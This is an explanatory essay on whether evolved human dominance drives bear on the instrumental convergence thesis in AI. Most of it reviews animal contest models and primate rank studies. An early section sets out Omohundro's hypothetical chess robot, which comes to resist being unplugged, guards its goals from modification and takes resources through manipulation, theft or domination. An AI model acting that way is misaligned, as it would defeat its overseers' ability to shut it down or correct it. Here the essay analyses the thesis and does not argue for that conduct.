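# Human dominance and acquisitiveness as products of natural selection, and what they show about instrumental convergence

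## What is the dispute about evolved power drives and instrumental convergence?

People compete for rank, wealth and influence, and many keep competing long after they have enough to live on. Evolutionary biologists and psychologists trace these motives to natural selection. They argue that ancestors who gained rank and resources tended to leave more surviving offspring, who inherited the inclination to seek them. The instrumental convergence thesis belongs to a different field, the theory of how goal-directed agents behave. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else.

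Some philosophers and computer scientists expect a sufficiently capable AI to seek power, meaning control over resources, options or other agents that can serve many purposes. Several well-known scientists reply that the desire for power is a peculiarity of one evolved species, not a property of intelligence. Defenders of instrumental convergence can respond that natural selection gave people an appetite for power because power is useful, and that it would be useful to almost anything else with a goal.

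### The objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the objection its best-known wording in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), writing that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal and that the goal itself comes from elsewhere, so making a system more intelligent does not give it new goals. Pinker attributes history's megalomaniacs to natural selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate, and adds that few forecasters imagine an AI that develops along female lines.

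Pinker returned to the point in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, "an inherently competitive process", so in human brains reasoning comes "bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources." A designed system did not evolve this way, so on this view it has no reason to have those goals. Pinker directs this argument at the fear of machines with a will to power. He answers the fear that a machine might do harm as a side effect of an innocent goal separately, mostly by appealing to competent engineering.

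The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They think people conflate intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in primate history, where intelligence helped individuals to dominate others and so to reproduce. But they write that intelligence, though useful for dominating others, does not generate the drive to do so "any more than horns do." They argue that AI systems never went through natural selection and never needed a survival instinct, so their makers can choose what their intelligence is used for.

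Zador and LeCun also compare other animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are intelligent and largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance at all. This is fairly good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce a dominance drive, since male and female elephants are presumably about equally clever. It is weaker evidence that the drive has nothing to do with usefulness, because the male elephants fight in just the circumstances where winning benefits them.

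John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, made a related argument in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015). He described humans and other animals as "motivated intelligences capable of taking action", and argued that because our ancestors faced particular problems, our imaginations "project primate dominance dramas onto AIs". The AIs of the time had at most trivial motives and a narrow set of possible actions, such as running a refinery or switching a furnace on and off. Tooby thought it would be insane to turn such systems into creatures full of desires, and he saw the foreseeable danger as coming from humans who actively want to dominate and have better and better tools for doing so. Much of this argument depends on the software of 2015 being passive, so it gives little guidance about systems that do pursue goals in the world, which are the kind the thesis concerns.

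### What the thesis claims

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share several drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." These include drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

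The standard illustration is a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, supposes that the robot's only final goal is to win as many games as possible against good players, and that it picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result when outcomes are weighted by their probability. The robot can't play chess if someone unplugs it, so a future in which that happens scores very low, and the robot acquires the instrumental goal of staying plugged in. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it acquires the goals of getting these too. If other agents hold the resources, then trade, manipulation, theft and domination all become possible ways to get them, even though nobody gave the robot a liking for any of these things.

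In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro later reduced each drive to a single conditional. The one about resources amounts to saying that if an agent wants to play good chess and would play better with more resources, it has a reason to acquire them. This argument requires that more resources would actually help, but it does not depend on the agent having evolved.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that certain instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that reaching them would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology,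 and resources. There are exceptions. An agent may find that getting more resources is not worth the effort if it lacks technology that makes them easy to acquire or use. The same may be true of an agent that competes with others of similar strength, as humans have throughout their history, though Bostrom concedes that nobody yet understands well how such competition affects instrumental convergence.

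Bostrom accepts the premise Pinker relies on most, that goals are extraneous to intelligence. His orthogonality thesis, the companion to his instrumental convergence thesis, is the very similar claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He also draws the same contrast as Pinker between evolved and designed minds. An intelligent alien that had evolved would probably care about food, injury, predators and offspring, and perhaps about its reputation if it came from a social species. An AI need not care about any of these for their own sake. Pinker, Zador and LeCun argue further that an AI will not want power unless someone designs it to. But according to the instrumental convergence thesis, an agent can pursue power without having it among its final goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pressed this point on LeCun in a 2019 exchange, which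 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower may or may not resist. He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, since failing to file leads to trouble that interferes with most other plans, but nobody would say people have a drive to file. Human ambition often does look like an urge, so it helps to reserve the term "power drive" for a motive to gain rank, control or wealth that the person feels as worth satisfying in itself. By this definition, the chess robot has an instrumental goal of getting money but no power drive, while an ambitious person may well have both.

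Bostrom also does not rest his case on human greed. He observes that people usually gather far more than their biological needs require, and he attributes much of this to concerns about status, mates, friends and influence. He then warns against inferring that an AI outside any competitive social world would be content with little, because with mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. The argument for the instrumental convergence thesis does not depend on the human case, and the dispute is about whether the human case strengthens or weakens it at all.

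### Selection and motives

Answering that requires some care about what natural selection is. The geneticist R. C. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced it to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Individuals of different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in this respect, so that fitness is heritable.

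While all three hold, the population will change, even if nothing in the process has a goal. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. When the mixture also contained a substance that inhibits copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. If both kept to those rates for an hour, the ratio of mutant to original RNA would grow roughly 40,000-fold. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every 1.0 minute. A trait's advantage can therefore depend on the environment.

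If a trait satisfies the three conditions, it may be expected to evolve, which is how the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reads a later version of them. The conditions do not specify which traits satisfy them. Lewontin also points out that selection does not require individuals to compete for anything scarce, which bears on Pinker's phrase about an inherently competitive process. Selection does involve rivalry in the sense that one type's share of the population grows at the expense of another's. But two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. A history of selection therefore predicts a taste for dominating rivals only if members of the species could gain offspring by winning contests with one another.

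Suppose the members of an ancestral group differed in how much they enjoyed the deference of others. If those who enjoyed it more left more surviving children, and the children took after them, that enjoyment would become more common. This could happen even if nobody wanted a large family or noticed any link between deference and having children.

Biologists mark the difference by separating ultimate explanations, which are about why a behaviour exists, from proximate explanations, which are about how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). "Our ancestors had more children when they had high rank" is ultimate. "She wants the promotion because she likes people to listen to her" is proximate, and both can be true of the same act. Pinker insists on the distinction too. In a passage reproduced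 in *Top 20 Steven Pinker Quotes*, he denies that people "literally strive to replicate their genes", since men would otherwise be queuing outside sperm banks. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* likewise proposes 15 motives with more immediate aims, ranging from eating nutritious food to having another person recognise one's status.

The distinction matters because "power is instrumental" can mean either that an agent seeks power because it has worked out that power would serve its ends, or that power in fact led to more offspring, whatever anyone was thinking. The chess robot is an example of the first. If the evolutionary account is right, human ambition began as an example of the second, and selection left people with a desire for power that feels like an end in itself.

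People also desire different things under this heading. Status is relative access to contested resources in a group, including the deference of others. Dominance is status that someone gains by being able and willing to make others worse off. Prestige is status that others grant freely to someone whose skill, knowledge or help they value. The contrast goes back to Henrich and Gil-White's *The evolution of prestige* (2001). The objectors write almost entirely about dominance. Bostrom's five convergent goals include resources but neither form of status, although either could be a way of getting resources from other people.

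### The reply and its three claims

Defenders of instrumental convergence agree with Pinker, Zador, LeCun and Tooby that selection produced human power drives, but dispute what follows from this. They argue that a motive to gain rank or wealth could spread only if rank and wealth helped those who had them, for example by bringing food, safety, allies or mates. Selection has no foresight, yet it arrived at power-seeking, much as the chess robot does by calculation. On this reading, the evolutionary origin of human ambition supports the thesis, because power proved useful for an end that has nothing special to do with power.

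This runs together three claims, each of which could be false while the others are true.

The usefulness claim is that power raised reproductive success, the number of surviving offspring an individual leaves. Zador and LeCun grant something close to this when they write that intelligence helped our ancestors to dominate others and to reproduce. Whether power had this effect is still an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fighting, rank, wealth and generosity, and between kinds of society. Power may not always have helped, because contests cause injuries and a dominant individual may provoke others to unite against it.

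The motive claim is that selection therefore produced motives to seek power. This inference needs its own support, because Lewontin's third condition has to hold for the motive itself. People must have differed in how much they wanted power, and their children must have taken after them. A rival explanation is that people want other things, such as comfort or their children's welfare, and pursue power because they can see that it helps. Human ambition would then be ordinary instrumental reasoning, which would fit the instrumental convergence thesis well and leave little for Pinker's alpha-male circuits to explain.

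The transfer claim, that the human case tells us something about agents that selection did not make, is the part of the reply that needs the most support. The instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of final goals, whereas selection favored our ancestors only by how many descendants they left. It also acted on primates who lived in groups, depended on one another and could seldom overpower everyone else. The human case may carry over if power was useful because food, safety and allies help with nearly any goal, but we can learn little from it about a chess robot if power was useful only for leaving descendants in that setting.

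## When does natural selection favour fighting over resources?

Fighting is the crudest way to gain power, so it is a good first test of the usefulness claim. A male that defeats his rivals may gain mates, territory or rank, but most fights within a species stop well short of killing. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but do not attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its side.

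Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, argued that this restraint benefits the species by keeping its members from killing one another. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted that selection between groups is usually strong enough to produce such restraint, and asked whether it could benefit the individual. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that no rare alternative can outcompete once most of the population follows it.

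The formal definition has two parts. Let E(I, J) be the average payoff, measured in offspring, to an animal that plays strategy I against an opponent that plays J. Then I is stable if, for every alternative J, either

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that a rare J does worse than the majority, or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that J does equally well while it is rare but falls behind once its players begin to meet each other.

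### The Hawk–Dove game

The standard model of such contests is the Hawk–Dove game, which appears in its simple form in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976). Textbooks often credit it to the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that the 1973 paper contains a more elaborate computer simulation.

Two animals meet over a resource that would add V to the winner's expected offspring. A Hawk escalates until it is injured or its opponent retreats. An injury reduces an animal's expected offspring by C. A Dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain V or lose C. When two Doves meet, each has an equal chance of getting the resource. The table gives the payoffs, with numbers for V = 4 and C = 10.

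| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| Payoff to a Dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

Neither strategy is stable here. A lone Hawk among Doves earns 4 while the Doves earn 2, so Hawks spread. A lone Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −3, so Doves spread too. The population settles where both do equally well. If p is the share of Hawks, this happens when

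p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2,

which simplifies to p = V/C. With these numbers Hawks settle at 40%. If they fall to 20%, a Hawk averages 2.6 and a Dove 1.6, so Hawks increase again, and if they rise to 60% a Hawk averages −0.2 and a Dove 0.8.

When 40% of the population are Hawks, animals average 1.2, whereas in a population of Doves they would average 2. Injuries account for the whole difference. Two Hawks meet in 16% of contests, and injuries in these contests reduce each animal's payoff by 5 on average, which lowers the population's average by 0.8. Selection has made every animal worse off because it favours whichever type has the higher payoff, even when this lowers the average. Grafen (1987) observed in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that games of this sort predict much more fighting than would be good for the population.

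The result holds only if V is less than C. If V is greater, a fight at even odds is worth having and Hawks take over completely. With V = 12 and C = 10, a population of Hawks averages 1, even though a population of Doves would average 6.

A stable share of 40% could mean that 40% of the animals always escalate and the rest never do, or that every animal escalates in 40% of its contests. We therefore can't tell from the model whether selection would produce a mix of aggressive and timid individuals or a single temperament that is aggressive only some of the time.

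In the 1973 simulation, Maynard Smith and Price let animals respond to each other during a fight. They programmed five strategies and ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. Hawks always fought dangerously, and Mice fled as soon as an opponent fought dangerously. Bullies attacked but backed down from anyone who kept fighting back. Retaliators fought dangerously only in reply, and Prober-Retaliators did the same but occasionally tried an attack. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk's average payoff was −19.5 and a Mouse's was +19.5. In a population of Retaliators, no strategy averaged more than the Retaliator's own 29.0.

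Maynard Smith and Price concluded that limited fighting benefits the individual if it is ready to hit back. Their claim that Retaliator is stable was too strong, because a Mouse does as well as a Retaliator against either type. Retaliator therefore narrowly fails the second part of the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy. Gale and Eaves soon showed that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies could also be stable under the same conditions. The outcome a species reaches would then depend on how its ancestors behaved.

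### Respect for owners

In most real contests, the animals are in different positions. Often one already holds the resource and the other has just arrived. Maynard Smith and Parker considered the rule "fight if owner, yield if intruder", which biologists call Bourgeois, and assumed that ownership affects neither strength nor the value of the resource.

Suppose that every animal is the owner in half its contests, and keep V = 4 and C = 10. Two Bourgeois animals never fight, because the intruder always retreats. Each gets 4 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 2. A Hawk that invades this population also gets 4 as owner, but as intruder it has to fight the owner and averages −3, so its overall average is 0.5. An invading Dove gets half the resource on average as owner, worth 2, and nothing as intruder, so it averages 1. Neither can spread, because both earn less than the Bourgeois animals.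 A Bourgeois population does as well as a population of Doves and is also stable, which a Dove population is not.

The opposite rule, "yield if owner, fight if intruder", also earns 2 against itself and is stable for the same reasons, so the arithmetic doesn't explain why owners usually win in nature.

The best-known evidence for the ownership rule came from speckled wood butterflies. In the summer of 1976 the zoologist Nick Davies watched males near Oxford perch in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and look out for females. When another male arrived, the two flew upwards in a short spiral and the newcomer left. Davies netted some owners, waited for other males to settle in the empty patches, and then released the original owners. The new occupant won every time, even if it had held the patch for only a minute or two. In five cases Davies slipped a second male into an occupied patch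 unnoticed. Both males then behaved as owners, and when they met they fought for an unusually long time.

Later studies of the same species found evidence against this apparent convention. Wickman and Wiklund (1983) filmed encounters for *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* and found that males fought aggressively over sunspots, with early encounters averaging 50 and 85 seconds. They also observed in the field that an owner that had left for a while could usually win his sunspot back. In *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund (2004) reported experiments on two populations and rejected both the idea that owners win by an arbitrary rule and the suggestion that they win because the sun has warmed their flight muscles. Their results suggested that the more aggressive males gradually come to hold the sunspots, then keep winning partly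 because they have won before.

Davies now largely agrees with this view. In an interview with Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, he said that he had accepted the arbitrary rule too quickly and that owners and intruders probably do differ in fighting ability. He still thinks the fights he saw were short because sunspots were plentiful that summer, so an intruder had little reason to risk much for one. He also regretted not checking whether the felt-tip spots he used to mark the males affected their success. They may have, since a more recent experiment, *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, found that small artificial ornaments could change which butterfly won.

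Butterflies have no weapons, and Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, argues that nobody has shown that they can reliably tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. Each male may be chasing the other in the hope that it is a receptive female, and give up when this begins to look unlikely. If so, the spiral flights are mistaken courtship and are poor evidence for any theory of fighting. A sunspot is still valuable to a male, though. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, released virgin females into a large cage with one sunspot and two males, and the resident mated about twice as often as the other male.

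Grafen raised a theoretical difficulty that applies far beyond butterflies. C, the future offspring an animal gives up by losing a fight, depends on how many it could have expected had it walked away. If only territory holders breed, territories last a long time, vacancies are rare and every animal respects ownership, an intruder that yields will almost certainly never breed. C is then close to zero, and fighting is the intruder's best option. Grafen called this the desperado effect. On this argument, respect for owners is stable only where each contest matters little, as when the territory is a patch of sunlight that will have moved on in two hours.

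Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) partly defend the idea that animals evolve to respect ownership in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*. In their model, the payoffs change with the population's behaviour. If landless animals fight often, many die, so those that wait get a vacancy sooner and waiting becomes more attractive. Owners then face fewer challengers, which makes a territory more worth defending. They ran the model under 1,000 random sets of conditions, each time starting with a population in which every animal always fights. The population kept fighting in 398 runs, evolved full or partial respect for owners in 592, and evolved the opposite rule, in which intruders always win, in only 10. Differences in fighting ability strengthened respect for owners only slightly.

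This makes a convention between equally strong rivals more plausible than the early models did, and it explains why the opposite rule is so rare. But no butterfly experiment shows that such a convention exists. Kokko and colleagues accept that the males Kemp and Wiklund studied did not respect ownership, and that strong males may simply have ended up as owners.

### Sizing up a rival

If strength decides most contests, it helps to know who is stronger before anyone gets hurt. Suppose an animal has a chance q of winning against a rival that is sure to escalate. Fighting brings qV − (1 − q)C on average and retreating brings 0, so fighting pays only if

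q > C/(V + C).

With V = 4 and C = 10, the animal should fight only if its chance of winning is above 71%. If C were 1, any chance above 20% would be enough. An animal that fought regardless of its opponent would leave fewer offspring, because it would enter many fights that it could have predicted losing.

The biologist Geoff Parker developed this idea in 1974. In *So we all choose our own assessment rules?* (Parker, 2019), he wrote that up to four quantities matter, namely each rival's fighting ability and the value each places on the resource. He argued that the pushing, roaring and posturing at the start of a contest evolved because they reveal relative fighting ability. Dangerous fights should then occur mainly between animals too evenly matched for these safer tests to show which is the better fighter.

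Maynard Smith and Parker analysed an example in which two animals butt heads for up to five rounds. Winning the contest adds 10 to an animal's fitness, and losing successive rounds reduces it by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The stronger animal has the same chance of winning every round, but neither knows at the start which of them is stronger. If that chance is 95% or more, the stable strategy is to leave after losing the first round, because one loss is nearly conclusive evidence of being weaker. If it is 70%, a single loss is weaker evidence, and the animal should stay until it has lost the third round. Equal opponents fight hardest because they learn nothing from the rounds that would make either give up, and 72% of animals continue to the fourth round while 28% leave after the first.

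In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein (1981) likewise found that selection favours short contests when fighting reduces fitness a lot relative to the benefit of the prize, when the rivals learn a lot from each round, and when they differ greatly in ability.

Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modelled this as the sequential assessment game. Each exchange of blows or displays gives both animals imprecise information about their relative strength. Their estimates improve as the exchanges accumulate, and an animal retreats once it is sufficiently sure that it is the weaker. Animals should therefore start with displays that take little energy and carry little risk of injury, though these reveal little, and save the more demanding and informative ones for close matches. Male cichlid fish fight in roughly this order,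 and so do red deer stags, which roar, then walk side by side, and only then lock antlers.

It is less clear that animals compare themselves with their opponents. Some may keep fighting until they reach the limit of their own endurance, without assessing their opponent. One test is whether fights are shorter when the winner is stronger, as they should be if the loser is assessing its rival. But Takeuchi notes that the same pattern appears if the loser merely gives up once its own exertion and the harm the winner inflicts together become too much.

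Assessment also creates an incentive to seem dangerous. In the 1973 simulation the best reply to a Hawk was to run away, so an animal that could pass for a reckless fighter would win without fighting. Maynard Smith and Price thought this might explain why some threat displays look like uncontrollable rage. If every animal bluffs, however, calling the bluff becomes worthwhile. They suggested that male elephants may have a signal that is hard to fake. During musth, a periodic state of frenzy, a dark fluid runs down the male's face from glands at the temples. Other elephants keep away, and the male may hold a higher rank for some time afterwards.

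The formula for q also explains why some animals fight to the death, since C shrinks when the loser has no future to protect. Newly emerged honeybee queens kill one another, although they are probably close relatives, because at most one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps fight over the females in a single fig, and Leimar and McNamara report that injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge per fig. Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, extended their assessment game to such cases and found that fighting depends a good deal on how the value of the prize compares with the value of the future. In Maynard Smith and Price's model, Hawk likewise became the best strategy when retreating unhurt carried the same penalty as a serious injury.

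*The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* acknowledges that observation has not confirmed Price's broader hope of showing that selection usually leads animals to settle conflicts peacefully. An animal has good reason to back down from a stronger rival if it has years of breeding ahead, but not if this is its only chance to breed.

### How repeated contests produce a hierarchy

Animals that live in groups meet the same rivals repeatedly, so fighting over every piece of food would be wasteful. Often, after a period of fighting, each pair has a dominant and a subordinate member, and the subordinate gives way without a new fight. In the extreme case, this produces a linear hierarchy, in which the top animal dominates all the others, the second dominates all but the first, and so on.

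One explanation is that every pair fights once, the stronger wins, and both remember the result. Another relies on winner and loser effects, in which winning a contest makes an animal more likely to win its next one, even against an opponent it has never met, and losing makes it more likely to lose. This makes sense if an animal is unsure of its own strength, because a defeat is evidence that it is weak. Such effects are common but not universal. For example, speckled wood males that lost contests in the personality experiment became bolder.

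Winner and loser effects can produce a hierarchy even when animals differ little in strength. Suppose four animals are equally strong, and A beats B by luck. A becomes more confident and B less so, which makes A more likely to beat C and B more likely to lose to D. Each result makes the next one more predictable, until most animals know whom to avoid. In *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022) simulated groups in which wins and losses reinforced themselves in this way, and hierarchies emerged without the animals having to reason about who had beaten whom.

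A model of this kind still needs an explanation of why selection would keep animals so easily discouraged. In an earlier model by Lee Dugatkin, an animal fights if its estimate of its own ability relative to its opponent's is above a fixed threshold. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* (Kura, Broom and Kandler, 2016) lets each individual choose its own threshold, so a readiness to fight has to benefit the animal on balance, given what the others do.

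Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, went further by simulating animals whose way of learning from fights could evolve. Hierarchies formed early in the season, and a pair typically settled which animal was dominant in their first contest. Fighting did more harm when more of the group's reproduction depended on rank, and when the top ranks took a larger share of that reproduction. Animals of middling rank fought the most, but those at the bottom often suffered the most damage, except when reproduction was heavily skewed toward the top and low-ranked animals could leave some offspring by staying out of fights.

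The possibility of opting out matters because subordinates have reason to accept a low rank only if they still have some chance of breeding or can expect to rise as they grow older. Subordinates with neither prospect, Grafen's desperadoes, have no reason to keep the peace. These models also cover only contests between two animals, which leaves out the coalitions that primates form.

### What this means for the usefulness claim

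These models cannot show that power raised our ancestors' reproductive success, because they measure V in offspring and so assume that winning helps. They show what kind of behaviour would spread if that assumption holds. Finding out whether winning helps, and how much, requires measurements like the mating counts of Bergman and colleagues.

Given that assumption, the usefulness claim holds for fighting only under certain conditions. Selection favours aggression that depends on the odds, the stakes and the rival, and it often favours submission. An animal that always fought for top rank would do badly in most of the populations described here, unless the prize outweighed the injuries or the animal had little chance of reproducing later. So if selection gave people a motive to dominate, it probably gave them an equally old readiness to back down. The tireless alpha male in Pinker's version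 of the objection doesn't fit this well. Animal fights also give defenders of instrumental convergence only limited support, since in many of these contests an animal leaves more offspring by letting a rival have the resource.

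## What do chimpanzees and bonobos gain from rank?

Models of animal contests assume that winning brings offspring, and most leave out alliances. Researchers can test that assumption and study the role of alliances in chimpanzees and bonobos, our two closest living relatives. They have followed some communities for decades and can now identify fathers from DNA in faeces. The two species have broadly similar societies. Males stay for life in the community where they grew up, most females move to another around adolescence, and members spend the day in smaller parties whose membership keeps changing.

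### How a male chimpanzee becomes alpha

*Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), by the primatologist Frans de Waal, is the best-known account. It describes a colony at the zoo in Arnhem in the Netherlands. In the mid-1970s the alpha male was Yeroen, whom most of the females supported. In 1976 another male, Luit, began to challenge him. Nikkie, a male younger than both, seldom confronted Yeroen directly, but he harassed the females who came to Yeroen's aid, so that Luit could face Yeroen alone. After months of displays and occasional fights, Yeroen submitted.

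As alpha, Luit began siding with the losers in other chimpanzees' quarrels, and females who had backed Yeroen began to support him. Although Yeroen could no longer become alpha himself, he could still decide who did. He allied with Nikkie, and together they displaced Luit. Nikkie became alpha, and Yeroen regained much of his lost access to fertile females. Their alliance broke down in 1980, and Luit became alpha again for some weeks, until Nikkie and Yeroen attacked him together one night and he died of his wounds.

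Any two of these males could defeat the third, so strength alone made none of them secure, and an ageing male was valuable because both of the others needed his support. Luit would probably have stayed alpha if rank had depended only on one-on-one fights. De Waal interpreted the males' behaviour as strategy, but simpler habits, such as siding with a regular companion against the current threat, might produce much the same events. The colony was also small, and a losing male could not leave.

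Wild chimpanzees at Gombe National Park in Tanzania show a similar pattern. *Fitness benefits of coalitionary aggression in male chimpanzees* (Gilby et al., 2013) found that a male was more likely to rise in rank and to father offspring if he formed coalitions with males who did not form coalitions with each other. Like Yeroen, such a male is a possible ally for several rivals.

### How many offspring alpha males father

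Wroblewski, Murray and colleagues (2009), in *Male dominance rank and reproductive success in chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii*, identified the fathers of 34 Gombe offspring from 33 pregnancies. They tested the priority of access model, in which males get access to fertile females in order of rank. If two females are fertile at once, the model predicts that the top two males will get access to one each and the other males to none.

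The general pattern fit the model, but low-ranking males fathered more offspring than it predicted. Alpha males accounted for 10 of the 33 pregnancies, and males ranked fifth or lower accounted for 16. Some low-ranking males led a female away from the others for a time, at the risk of meeting hostile neighbours. They also tended to mate with younger females, whom male chimpanzees find less attractive.

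A male's rank at the time of a conception is a poor guide to his whole career. Frodo, a male at Gombe, fathered seven of the 33 pregnancies, three while he was alpha and four while he ranked second or fifth. The qualities that make a male alpha may also help him father offspring before he reaches that rank, in which case the rank itself accounts for only part of his reproductive success.

*Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* (Feldblum, Krupenye and colleagues, 2021) covers 56 conceptions at Gombe, a sample that overlaps with the earlier one. Alpha males fathered 20% of the offspring. The community had about 12 mature males at a time, so an equal share would have been about 8%. Each rank from second to tenth accounted for roughly 7–10%. Among the males below alpha, rank had no clear direct effect on paternity, though the sample is too small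 to rule out a moderate one.

On these figures, most of the benefit of rank comes from becoming alpha, which only 12 of the 36 males who survived to the age of 16 ever did. Other males could do well through their companions. Feldblum and colleagues counted how many other males each male travelled with unusually often in parties of four or fewer. Among males below the alpha, one standard deviation more of these companions went with 76% higher odds of fathering a given infant. A bond with the alpha that was one standard deviation stronger went with 44% higher odds. Bonds with the second-ranked male showed no such link, which suggests that alphas tolerate matings by their friends. Healthy males may attract more companions and also father more offspring, but that would not easily explain why bonds with the alpha in particular mattered.

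Feldblum, Wroblewski and colleagues found from 17 years of Gombe data that males can also gain offspring by using force against females (*Sexually coercive male chimpanzees sire more offspring*). Newton-Fisher (2010) reported that alpha males at Budongo in Uganda fathered a disproportionate number of the offspring. There is therefore good evidence that rank is useful to male chimpanzees, but the benefit is moderate, and a male who never becomes alpha can still leave many descendants.

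### Territory as a shared gain

Male chimpanzees also fight together for land. Between 1998 and 2008, members of the Ngogo community in Uganda killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups, 13 of whom lived in one area to the north-east. In 2009 the Ngogo chimpanzees moved into that area, which enlarged their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%.

*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares the three years before this expansion with the three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. At the later rates, a female who lived to 50 would have 7.4 offspring who reached age three, compared with 2.2 at the earlier rates. Males of the community fathered all the infants, so the males who had done the killing shared in the gain.

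Wood and colleagues think that the extra land improved the mothers' diet, and that too few neighbours survived to threaten infants much. They checked whether the trees had borne more fruit and found that they had not. But this was a single expansion, without a comparison group. The estimated difference in the infants' risk of death is very uncertain, ranging from 1.5-fold to more than 20-fold, and some of it could reflect an unusually bad few years before the expansion. Ngogo was also an exceptionally large community, with 154 members soon after the expansion. Its males could often outnumber their neighbours, and contest models predict that animals will attack when the odds are strongly in their favour. A smaller community might lose more by fighting than it gained.

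These results bear on the instrumental convergence thesis more directly than an alpha male's matings do, because land brought food and safety, which help with many ends besides reproduction. According to *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*, high-ranking female chimpanzees at Gombe reproduce faster, probably because they feed in the richest areas. *Effects of infant age and sex, and maternal parity* notes that the females at Ngogo form no hierarchy, so the benefit of female rank may depend on local conditions.

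### Bonobo females and their sons

Adult male chimpanzees dominate all the females. Male bonobos are also larger than females but often give way to them. Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, compiled records from six wild communities and found that males submitted in 61% of 1,786 conflicts between the sexes. This share ranged from 18% to 100% across communities and years. The average female outranked about 70% of the males, but in every community a male held the top rank in at least some years.

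Researchers tested three explanations for females' power over males. The first relies on winner and loser effects. If males fight each other a lot, some lose so often that they start losing to females too, so females should have more power where there are more males. The second is that males gain less from aggression when several females seem fertile at once, because no male can guard them all. The data didn't support the predictions of either explanation. The third is that females gain power by joining together to attack males. Females directed 85% of their coalitions at males, and they ranked higher in the communities and years in which they formed more coalitions.

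The detailed data cover only 15 years of observation from five communities, and the link fell just short of statistical significance under one reasonable way of modelling the differences between communities. Females may also attack males more readily where they already outrank them. Still, the data are fairly good evidence that weaker individuals can gain power over stronger ones by acting together, as human groups sometimes do against a bully.

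Female bonobos are some evidence against Pinker's view that the wish to dominate is part of an alpha-male psychology, but they may not want power for its own sake. At Wamba in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, females formed coalitions mostly after a male had attacked one of them, and at two other sites they did so after a male had attacked their young. A female who joins a coalition may only want to stop the attack, even if the males are more deferential afterwards.

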